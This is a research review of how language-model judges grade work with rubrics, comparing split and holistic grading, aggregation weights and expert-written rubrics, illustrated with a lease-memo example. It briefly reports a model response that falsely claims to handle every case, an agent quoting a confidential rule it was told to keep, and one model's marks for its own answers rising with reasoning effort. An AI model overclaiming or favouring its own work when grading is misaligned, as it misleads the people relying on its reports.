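To a lawyer, leaving out the repairs condition ruins the lease memo, but leaving out the landlord's registered address makes no difference. A list is therefore too strict if it gives every omission the same weight and too lenient if it ignores omissions.

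Another of Zhang's checks suggests that this strictness can make judges reject many good answers. Two models answered 50 ASQA questions each in their own words, and Zhang labelled the full answers "supported" and shortened versions "partially supported". Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. Compared with holistic grading, splitting made two of the three judges less accurate overall and the third only one point more accurate. The labels are very noisy, though, because nobody had checked that the full answers were complete, and a quarter of the "shortened" versions were the full answer with an extra full stop.

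### Five grading methods and four sets of expert grades

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used grades from people instead of constructed labels. Their study for RAND, an American policy research organisation, covered four sets of work:

| Set | Work | Source of the gold grade |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by school pupils | Two or three expert graders, one overall score from 1 to 6 |
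| HarmBench | 596 model responses to harmful requests | Three people, whose separate scores from 0 to 1 add up to 0–3 |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers by a small model to specialist biology questions | Three biologists with doctorates, one point for each item on a list of up to 22 |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by models to order DNA online | One of three biologists with doctorates, a success score from 0 to 6 |

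The simplest method gave the judge the original rubric and asked for a score in one call. Two others changed the prompt but graded the same way. In one, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and in the other, software tuned the prompt automatically. The last two methods split the grading into parts. For BioTAQ and TwistDNA, the judge assessed one item per call as met or not met, and the team added up the results. For PERSUADE and HarmBench, a model turned the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria and sub-criteria.

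The next table shows the average error as a fraction of the full scale, first with the single rubric and then with split grading.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
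| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

Splitting the rubric into items increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions are all on BioTAQ, where splitting helped the smaller models, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default, with item-by-item grading as an option for smaller models or long lists.

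The HarmBench and PERSUADE results are weaker evidence against decomposition than they look, because the split condition also changed the rubric and its weights. A model rewrote the rubric, and an algorithm chose the weights that worked best on 85 synthetic examples written by one model and graded by another. The team suspects that this overfit the grading to those examples. Rewriting a rubric can also raise error when the grading isn't split. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436 when it gave a single score with the more detailed rubric.

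The BioTAQ and TwistDNA comparisons are better controlled, since the item-by-item judge used the same rubric template. But BioTAQ has only 48 answers. GPT-4.1's 95% interval was 0.086 to 0.163 with the single rubric and 0.096 to 0.201 item by item, so its apparent loss could easily be due to chance. Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two intervals just touch.

All five judges are older models that answer without extended reasoning. The team left out reasoning models because they cost more, take longer and give less reproducible grades. A model that reasons at length may go through the criteria one by one even when prompted for a single score, which would make the two methods more alike.

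The study also included a very small human pilot. Three administrative assistants graded 47 PERSUADE essays each, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. On the essays, the human graders' average error was 0.159, compared with 0.134 for GPT-4.1 with the single rubric. On the biology answers, it was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1. After the team allowed for differences between individual graders, only the gap on the essays was significant.

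The pilot does not measure what a rubric adds, because all six people had the experts' rubric. On BioTAQ, they were also instructed to score each item 0 or 1, so they graded item by item while GPT-4.1 graded everything at once. It is unclear whether they could look things up, because the main text says the instructions discouraged it, while the appendix says the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

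Grading 47 essays took each person about five hours and cost $300 at RAND's rates, while GPT-4.1 did it in ten seconds for $0.19. Grading the biology answers took each person four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. Human grading cost about 1,500 times as much, or about 400 times as much at the wages Dev and colleagues assume for online crowd workers. These estimates exclude the experts' work on the rubrics and the gold grades.

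### A large gain on legal answers

The legal evidence points the other way. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) graded models' answers to legal questions from several jurisdictions with a method called DeCE. To measure recall, DeCE extracts requirements from a gold answer and checks whether the model's answer meets each one. To measure precision, it splits the model's answer into elements and checks each one against the gold answer.

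DeCE's scores correlated with those of legal experts at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a model judge that gave each answer a single score and 0.12 for traditional text-matching measures. *Thomson* (2026), a later account by DeCE's developers, adds that there were four experts, each with at least ten years of legal practice or academic work. It claims that DeCE closes most of the gap between single-score judging and agreement among human experts. By the recovery formula, DeCE's improvement over the single-score judge covers 66% of the distance to a perfect correlation. If the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.85, the improvement would cover 86% of the distance to that level.

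But DeCE takes its criteria from a gold answer to the same question, so the judge effectively has the solution. A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 5 has no comparable information unless its prompt also includes the gold answer. In Lin's experiment with exam questions, the official answer made a much bigger difference than the criteria did. If the single-score judge worked without the gold answer, that alone could account for much of the gap between 0.35 and 0.78.

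Even a single-score judge given the gold answer would have less information than DeCE. According to *Thomson*, DeCE's recall requirements come only from the part of the gold answer that sets out the required information, so they identify which omissions matter. Zhang's reference-splitting judges lacked this information, and they rejected most of the answers that models had written in their own words. A fair comparison would give a single-score judge the gold answer with the required parts marked. If that judge stayed near 0.35, the gain would come from decomposition.

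### One call or one call per criterion

Zhang's judges worked through their lists in a single call, while RAND's item-by-item method used a separate call for each item. Huynh and colleagues tested both arrangements. Besides essays, they used InfoBench, a dataset in which three experts graded how well models had followed instructions. The experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about parts of the instruction. This is how well the judges' grades agreed with the corresponding human grades (Kendall's tau):

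| Judge | One overall score | Questions in separate calls | All questions in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

When the judges answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which the judge forms an early impression and then keeps confirming it. The errors on different questions are then correlated, so they don't cancel out. With a separate call for each question, the judge starts afresh each time but has to read the response again.

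Separate calls made less difference on the essays. They usually helped Llama, but GPT-4o did better on some traits when it scored all the traits together. It is therefore hard to say how much Zhang's candidate-splitting judges lost by working in one call. Those judges also had no entry for omissions, which separate calls would not have fixed.

The advantage of one overall score in the table is also less clear because the columns use different gold labels. Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores with the experts' overall scores, and yes-or-no answers with the experts' yes-or-no answers. One kind of label may be easier to match than the other.

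The essays gave mixed results too. On one of the three sets, GPT-4o matched human graders better on most traits than on overall quality, but on the other two it usually matched them better on overall quality. Huynh and colleagues suggest that grading traits separately helps when the holistic rubric is complicated, as it was for the first set. But Llama's agreement with human graders on that set was 0.576 for overall quality, higher than for any trait, so the explanation doesn't fit Llama.

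Studies also use the word "holistic" in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it for a judge that reads the whole rubric at once but returns a verdict on each criterion. In this report's terms, that is decomposed grading in a single call, the arrangement that performed very poorly on InfoBench.

Kucia and colleagues found higher agreement with humans, measured by kappa, on overall scores (0.60 at best) than on trait scores (0.32 and 0.41 on two datasets). However, the overall and trait scores were for different essays, and kappa tends to be low when the human scores vary little, as they did on the dataset with six traits. For some traits in that dataset, the average error was no worse than for overall scores. It was 0.43 for cohesion, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.60 for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 6.

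The more useful finding is that Llama 3.1 70B, with the short prompt, was too harsh on all six traits of that dataset. It scored grammar 1.04 points lower than the human graders did. Averaging the traits therefore leaves a score 0.66 points too low. A firm could correct such a bias with a few human grades. For grammar, five essays were enough to detect it.

Errors that vary in direction are less of a problem. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examines written answers by students in economics and medical education. For 91 of 103 criteria, the best model could replace one human grader without lowering agreement among the graders. Adding up the criterion scores smoothed out the differences between criteria.

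Splitting rubrics can also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) replaced rating scales with yes-or-no checklists, which raised the average agreement among 12 model judges by 0.45, and it also reports a strong correlation with human judgement. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that splitting rubrics into smaller criteria and clarifying their wording made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. Judges will all give the same answer to a clear question like "Does the memo cite the lease?", even if it has little to do with the quality of the advice.

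### When splitting is likely to help

How the experts reached the gold grade is the best guide to whether splitting will help. On BioTAQ, they gave a point for each item on a list, so an item-by-item judge repeats their procedure. This was the only one of RAND's four sets on which splitting helped any judge. The HarmBench grade essentially depends only on whether the model did the harmful thing. When that is split into a tree of nine sub-criteria, a polite refusal can earn partial credit on each one, which may be why the errors roughly doubled or worse. Similarly, in Zhang's experiment, splitting the reference did best when the label counted missing claims and worst when it did not.

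The effect of item-by-item grading also depends on the judge's ability. On BioTAQ, the higher a judge's single-rubric error, the more it benefited from grading item by item. The worst judge gained most, the next two gained a little, and the two best lost a little. With item-by-item grading, all five had errors between 0.136 and 0.155, so the choice of model hardly mattered. Dev and colleagues think that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones manage. TwistDNA fits this pattern only in part. Item-by-item grading made all five judges worse there, including the weak ones, but most already had errors so low that there was little to gain.

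A list can help even a strong judge if it names something the judge would otherwise skip. Opus 4.6, the best of Zhang's judges, gained 12.5 points on ASQA from splitting the reference. When it graded holistically, it missed 30% of the half-answers, but a missing date is not hard to see once it is on a list. The repairs clause in the lease memo is the same kind of flaw, so a rubric that names the clause should help even a capable model, but one that breaks "clarity" into five parts probably won't.

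The rule that combines the separate verdicts into a grade can cancel these gains. On InfoBench, Huynh and colleagues ranked responses by the proportion of "yes" answers, which gives every question the same weight. The rankings from the experts' own answers agreed with their overall scores at only about 0.53 to 0.55, and GPT-4o's single overall score agreed with those same expert scores at 0.536. Under this rule, even a judge that answered every question exactly as the experts did would have predicted their overall scores only about as well as GPT-4o's single score did.

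## Whether criterion scores add up to a correct overall grade

A rubric can give a wrong overall grade in two ways. The judge may mark individual criteria differently than an expert would, or the marks may be right but add up to a total that ranks the work differently than an expert would. The experts' own answers on InfoBench showed that accurate marks don't guarantee an accurate total. Most studies check only the marks, because that requires only a second person to fill in the same form. Checking the total requires an overall grade that doesn't come from the rubric.

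### How well judges mark single criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance from 182 professionals, who also wrote 19,356 criteria for them. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several models marked each criterion as met or not met in answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603 against 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.801 against 0.813. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts somewhat less, with a kappa of 0.535.

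*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also compared model judges with human annotators, using long reports by commercial research agents. The judges marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", and three strong models matched the annotators with a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised the scores by 16 to 22 points, to between 0.72 and 0.76. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the rise comes simply from having two categories instead of three. A judge who guesses at random among three equally common verdicts scores about 0.33 before the merge and about 0.50 after it. The annotators had strong backgrounds in science or technology and worked on subjects they were familiar with, but they were not specialists in each report's subject.

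Judges differ more in accuracy on harder criteria. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had four models mark whole checklists for responses to instructions, and discarded every criterion on which all four models agreed. The models then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. Where they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons and gave verdicts, and the criteria on which these two agreed became the hard subset. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%. On the hard subset, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro's was 83.0% and o3's was 84.8%.

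The score for o3 overstates its accuracy because o3 helped produce the labels. People agreed with the labels on only 85% of a sample from the whole benchmark, so some of the other judges' apparent errors may be correct. Since the subset leaves out every criterion that was easy for the four models, scores on it are also a poor guide to accuracy on a typical criterion. But they show that the choice of judge matters. On another benchmark, Pan and colleagues had three models mark the same set of responses with a full checklist and no reasoning, and the overall scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With a separate call for each criterion and reasoning before each verdict, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%.

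The most recent of these tests, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents' research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and transcripts of coding agents, which averaged 49,400. On the reports, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for human annotators. On the transcripts, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The comparison probably favours the humans, because the team made the gold labels by settling disagreements between two sets of human verdicts.

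The models mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion or by requiring something the criterion didn't. In one case, an agent rightly refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted the confidential rule requiring it to refuse. A judge still passed it on the criterion that prohibited quoting such rules, apparently because the refusal was correct. The errors of three strong judges, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the transcripts, so a second model could catch many of the first one's errors.

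Strong models now mark clear criteria about as well as people do. But the researchers had selected or written the criteria to be clear. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to contain everything needed to mark it, which rules out lines such as "States every condition on the right to leave". The high agreement therefore doesn't show how well models mark vaguer criteria, or whether the totals are right.

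### Fifty-one lawyers and two ways of grading

*JudgmentBench* tests total rubric scores on 30 tasks from a private collection by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include drafting a summary of a credit agreement and finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Some criteria award points, and others deduct them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

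The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three quality levels for each task. The prompts were identical except for a profile that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The team generated 50 versions at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

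The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the rest came through a data company. For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one from each level, and either scored them all with the rubric or picked the better output in each pair. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

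| | Rubric totals | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate (share of pairs in the intended order) | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rubric totals were only slightly better than chance, which would give a rank correlation of 0 and a win rate of 0.5. Lack of expertise can't easily explain this, since lawyers both wrote and applied the rubrics. A layperson who filled in these rubrics exactly as the lawyers did would produce equally inaccurate totals.

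### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

The methods differ by 0.758 in rank correlation but by only 0.127 in win rate, mainly because many lawyers' verdicts are pooled before their rank correlation with the intended order is calculated.

Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 preferences, so the majority can be much more accurate than a single lawyer. If every lawyer independently picks the intended output 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 picks it about 93% of the time. If each picks it 54.2% of the time, the majority picks it about 64% of the time.

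The scale exaggerates the difference further, because a ranking of three levels without ties can only have a correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and reversing the whole order lowers it to −1.

To pool the preferences, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each quality level a strength θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

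If lawyers prefer A to B two times out of three, A's strength is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. For the rubrics, the team averaged the totals at each level. Adding lawyers makes this average more precise but doesn't correct a rubric that gives the better work fewer points. Even after averaging, the rubrics scored "good" above "intermediate" on only 60% of tasks and "excellent" above "good" on 53%, and neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

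The win rate is therefore the better guide when one lawyer grades each memo, and the rank correlation is better when a firm can pool many verdicts. By the win rate, a single lawyer's preference is still wrong one time in three.

### Model judges on the same outputs

The team also tried eight model judges, and all of them had a higher win rate with preferences than with rubrics. These are five of them:

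| Judge | Rubric totals | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.427 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.449 | 0.702 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.465 | 0.890 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.446 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.533 | 0.820 |

Four of these five models did worse than chance with the rubrics. With preferences, all but GPT-5.4 recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did. The intended order was almost the same as the order of length, so this result doesn't show that those models are better judges of legal work.

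### How much of the advantage is length

In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the output at the higher quality level was also longer. A program that always picked the output with more words would have been more accurate than every lawyer and model in the table.

To measure the effect of length, the team asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The "excellent" output stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it. The lawyers preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

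The team then assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the contribution of length and *Q* is the contribution of everything else,

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437.

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share that length does not explain.

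For outputs of equal length, the model implies a win rate of 57%. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 57% covers only pairs with an excellent output and length may have raised the rubric totals too. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and rubric score (about 0.24 to 0.28) for two of their three research agents. The repeat experiment covered only preferences, so nobody knows how the two methods would compare on outputs of equal length.

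Preferring a longer output isn't necessarily a bias, because a memo may be longer because it covers the repairs clause, and a lawyer would be right to prefer it. Rewriting the weaker outputs to a word target may also have added useful content. But the lawyers' preference for the excellent output mostly disappeared once it was no longer the longer one, so it is too strong to conclude from the 0.908 that preferences recover quality.

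### Other reasons for caution

The gold label here is the quality level that the prompt asked for, such as "good" or "excellent". A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" outputs in 69 of 100 pairs. But asking a model for excellent work doesn't ensure that a client would be better off with it. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience picked the higher level only 55.7% of the time, less often than any other group. With so few lawyers, this may be chance, but it would also be expected if the levels differed mostly in ways that very experienced lawyers don't care about.

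The outputs may also have differed little on what the rubrics measured. When the team compared outputs from two levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent outputs earned more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six dimensions in the prompts, and most of those matched completeness. An output with deeper analysis or better judgement could easily earn the same points as a shallower one that covered the same topics.

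This could mean that the rubrics missed real differences in quality, or that the levels differed mainly in style and length, which the rubrics were right to ignore. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that rubrics written and applied by experts can fail to reproduce an intended ranking, but not how often they fail to reproduce the ranking a careful lawyer would give.

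Preferences also show only which of two memos is better. Both may be unsafe to send, so a firm that has to approve or reject each memo needs a fixed standard as well. Preferences don't show the author what to correct, and their speed advantage shrinks as the number of memos grows. At the median times, comparing every pair among three memos takes about 6 minutes and scoring all three with a rubric takes 14, but for six memos both methods take about 29 minutes. Larger groups would need a design that skips most of the pairs.

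### Two memos with correct marks in the wrong order

An invented example shows how correct marks can produce a wrong ranking. Memo A is the original lease memo, which omits the condition about repairs. Memo B states that condition and all the others, but it's full of legal jargon and never works out the last date for notice. A senior lawyer applies the five-line rubric to both and makes no mistakes:

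| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the clause that lets the tenant leave early | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the notice period and the last date for notice | 2 | Yes | No |
| States every condition on the right to leave | 4 | No | Yes |
| Tells the client what to do and by when | 2 | Yes | No |
| Is clear to a reader without legal training | 1 | Yes | No |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

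Memo A gets the higher total score, but the lawyer would much rather send Memo B, because Memo A's client may end up paying five more years of rent, while Memo B's client will only have to ask for the date. More accurate marking can't fix the ranking, because every mark is already correct.

#### Weights

The most obvious fault is that the repairs condition carries too little weight. Memo A earns 6 points from the other criteria and Memo B earns 1, so any weight above 5 for the conditions puts Memo B first. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the same problem in rubrics that weight every criterion equally, where several minor style points can together outweigh factual correctness.

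It also warns that overlapping criteria count the same quality more than once. Memo B loses four points for one missing date because the second and fourth criteria both require it. If the firm merges the two criteria into one worth two points, Memo A scores 4 out of 8 and Memo B scores 5, and the ranking is right without changing the weight on conditions.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a way to find weights that are too low by calculating what fraction of the score a piece of work can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. For the lease rubric this is 60%, which is what Memo A scored. To lower it to the 20% that the senior lawyer gave the memo, the criterion on conditions would need a weight of 24 against 6 for all the others combined. Capping the grade of any memo that fails the criterion is simpler than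 using such a large weight.

Even deliberately steep weights can leave this fraction high when a rubric is long. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria. Within a category, failing one "ultra important" criterion lowers the score more than failing up to five merely important ones. The heaviest criterion, whether the final calculation is accurate, carries only 10.36% of the total weight when all the criteria apply. A spreadsheet that got the calculation wrong and everything else right would score almost 90%.

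Sharma and colleagues label some criteria mandatory but still add them into the same weighted sum as the rest. They acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish.

#### Penalties

Deductions can reverse a ranking because longer and more ambitious work contains more statements that a judge can fault. This is what happened to GPT-5.4 on the legal tasks, where it gave the following average points:

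| Quality level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Points earned rose with quality, but deductions rose faster between "good" and "excellent", so the "excellent" outputs had the lowest total. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which "excellent" scored above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%.

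For the lawyers' scores, the same change raised it only from 57% to 63%. GPT-5.4 may have deducted points for harmless material, or it may have found real errors that busy lawyers missed. A firm would have to read the deductions to find out. It shouldn't drop penalties just because the ranking improves without them, since a memo that invents a legal right deserves to lose points.

#### Missing criteria

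Suppose two further memos both meet all five criteria, but one also wrongly tells the client that the landlord must return the deposit within a week. The rubric has no criterion for false statements, so both memos score 10. Changing the weights can't separate them, because they have the same mark on every criterion. The only remedies are to add a criterion or have someone read the whole memo.

A missing criterion can also put the worse memo ahead. If the accurate memo were slightly unclear, it would lose a point and rank below the one with the false statement.

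#### Interactions

In an interaction, the value of meeting one criterion depends on whether the memo meets another. Suppose the lawyer grades four memos that differ only in whether they state the repairs condition and whether they tell the client to send notice by 1 March:

| | No instruction to the client | Clear instruction to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the repairs condition | 1 | 0 |
| States the repairs condition | 5 | 10 |

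Clear instructions make a complete memo better, but they make an incomplete one worse, because the client acts on it without asking questions. A weighted sum can't represent this because it gives clear instructions the same weight whether or not the memo is complete. A positive weight wrongly raises the score of an incomplete memo, and a negative weight wrongly lowers the score of a complete one.

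People's overall grades do seem to contain interactions between criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studied how reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, combine scores on separate criteria into an overall rating. A weighted sum predicted ratings worse than every more flexible model tested, and the effect of a higher score on one criterion depended substantially on the other scores. The reviewers' way of combining scores isn't necessarily right, but if experts' overall grades are the gold labels, a weighted sum will miss part of how the experts arrived at them.

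### Whether a better formula is enough

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weights from the aggregation method, which is how a formula converts and combines the marks. The usual method is a plain sum. One alternative replaces each yes or no with the judge's estimated probability that the work meets the criterion. This gives partial credit for doubtful cases but changes little when the judge is confident, since the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1. It also leaves out interactions between criteria if the formula still adds the results.

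There is some evidence that changing the formula makes little difference in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the marks the same and compared several ways of weighting and grouping them. None was consistently better, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. This is consistent with the fact that no formula can make up for missing criteria. But the paper compared general-purpose formulas, which may all treat a fatal omission like any other lost mark. Capping the grade of memos that omit the repairs condition would change few grades in a large benchmark, but it would still matter a great deal to the client with the leaking roof.

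The law firm can find out where its rubric loses accuracy by adding one condition to its experiment. The layperson with the rubric graded about 74% of the memos correctly, and the second lawyer, who graded without it, about 82%. If another lawyer filled in the rubric for the same memos, and 76% of the grades were correct when the firm applied the usual rule to those marks, then teaching the layperson to mark criteria like a lawyer would gain only about two points. Closing the remaining six-point gap would require better criteria or a better rule.

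To decide which, the firm can look for memos that have identical marks on the criteria but received different overall grades from its lawyers, who graded without the rubric. If the lawyers agree on which memo is better, a criterion is probably missing. If the firm finds few such memos, it can fit new weights on half of the memos and test them on the other half, then check whether allowing for interactions improves the result. Five yes-or-no criteria have only 32 combinations of marks, so 200 memos may be enough to find the important interactions. With 20 criteria there are over a million combinations, so a lawyer will have to say in advance which failures make the rest of the memo worthless.

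## Who wrote the rubric and how much expertise it carries

With the senior lawyer's rubric, the layperson grades 74% of the lease memos correctly instead of 62%. It isn't clear whether the layperson checked the advice against the lease or only looked for the statements the rubric named.

The client with the leaking roof only needs the grade to be right, whether the layperson has learned to verify this kind of advice or has only applied the lawyer's judgement. But when a memo concerns a different lease, a layperson who has learned to verify the advice can check it, while one who has only applied the lawyer's judgement needs the lawyer to spend hours writing another rubric. And on work that no expert can judge, nobody can write a rubric that contains the expert's answer.

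How much is left for the judge to do depends largely on what the author knew:

| What the author had | Criterion on the right to leave | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | "States that the right lapses if repairs are outstanding" | Find the statement in the memo |
| Expertise and the client's question | "Covers any conditions in the schedules" | Read the schedules and recognise a condition |
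| A general idea of good legal memos | "Is accurate and complete" | Know the law and the lease |
| Only what the judge knows, because the judge wrote it | "Explains clearly how to give notice" | Notice what the rubric left out |

### Rubrics written from the correct answer

Lin's examination experiment is close to a pure case of the first row. GPT-5.6 Sol compiled the scoring guides, but the expertise in them came from the examiners' own documents. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then used the guides to grade the answers at three levels of reasoning effort each, which made six judges. The choice of judge hardly mattered. Differences between judges explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 95.6% for differences between answers. More reasoning effort changed the average mark a judge gave by at most 0.006 of full marks, although it raised the marks Luna earned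 for its own answers by 0.143. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded no more reliably.

Lin concludes that grading needs a rubric rather than intelligence, but if a judge's ability makes no difference to its grades, the judge probably isn't verifying much itself. Ability began to matter again when Lin removed the official answers and the judges had to work them out themselves. More reasoning then brought Luna's marks closer to the panel's original marks, with an average difference of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. DeCE, the method that correlated well with legal experts, also took its criteria from gold answers, so its success may be equally weak evidence that the judge could verify legal advice alone.

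On the six questions without published criteria, the intraclass correlation was only 0.466 because different answers got nearly the same marks, not because the judges disagreed more. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 8.0% of full marks, compared with 8.5% and 9.2% on the questions with detailed criteria.

The answers' average marks had a standard deviation of 0.043 on these questions and 0.22 to 0.28 elsewhere. A smaller spread lowers the correlation even when judges' errors stay the same size. For example, if judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.05²), or 0.94. If the true scores' standard deviation is 0.045, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45.

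The missing criteria may not explain why the marks were so close. Four of the six questions were essays, and the judges gave essays nearly identical marks even when they had a scoring guide with 26 levels. Either the models wrote equally good essays or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and without human markers there is no way to know which.

The experiment that removed the official answers from the same questions is better evidence that guidance matters. Here too, the correlation fell partly because the marks covered a narrower range, but the marks also became less accurate, at least compared with the original marks.

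### Expert rubrics written without the answer

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters, and a judge has to pick the better response in each pair. The correct choices come from existing preference datasets. Nine annotators, some practitioners and some doctoral students, wrote the rubrics from the requests alone, without an official answer or the responses to be judged. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts into a list of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria.

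Each model then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. These are the percentages it got right:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
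| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every model did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge in the table, did much better with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

Two of the judges scored below 50% without a rubric, worse than chance. The team had deliberately kept pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs with complicated requests or faulty reasoning. This makes the unaided scores lower than they would be on ordinary work and leaves a rubric more room to help.

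One request is for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles every case. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit that handling every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead requires a particular parsing library and design pattern, so it favours a response that falsely claims to handle everything over one that honestly covers a subset. The human author did the hardest part of judging the response by recognising that the request was unrealistic and writing that into the rubric.

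Hiding the responses from rubric writers stops them from fitting the criteria to a particular pair, but they can still put their own answer into the rubric. That is a good use of an expert, though a judge who then picks the honest response may not have understood why the request is impossible.

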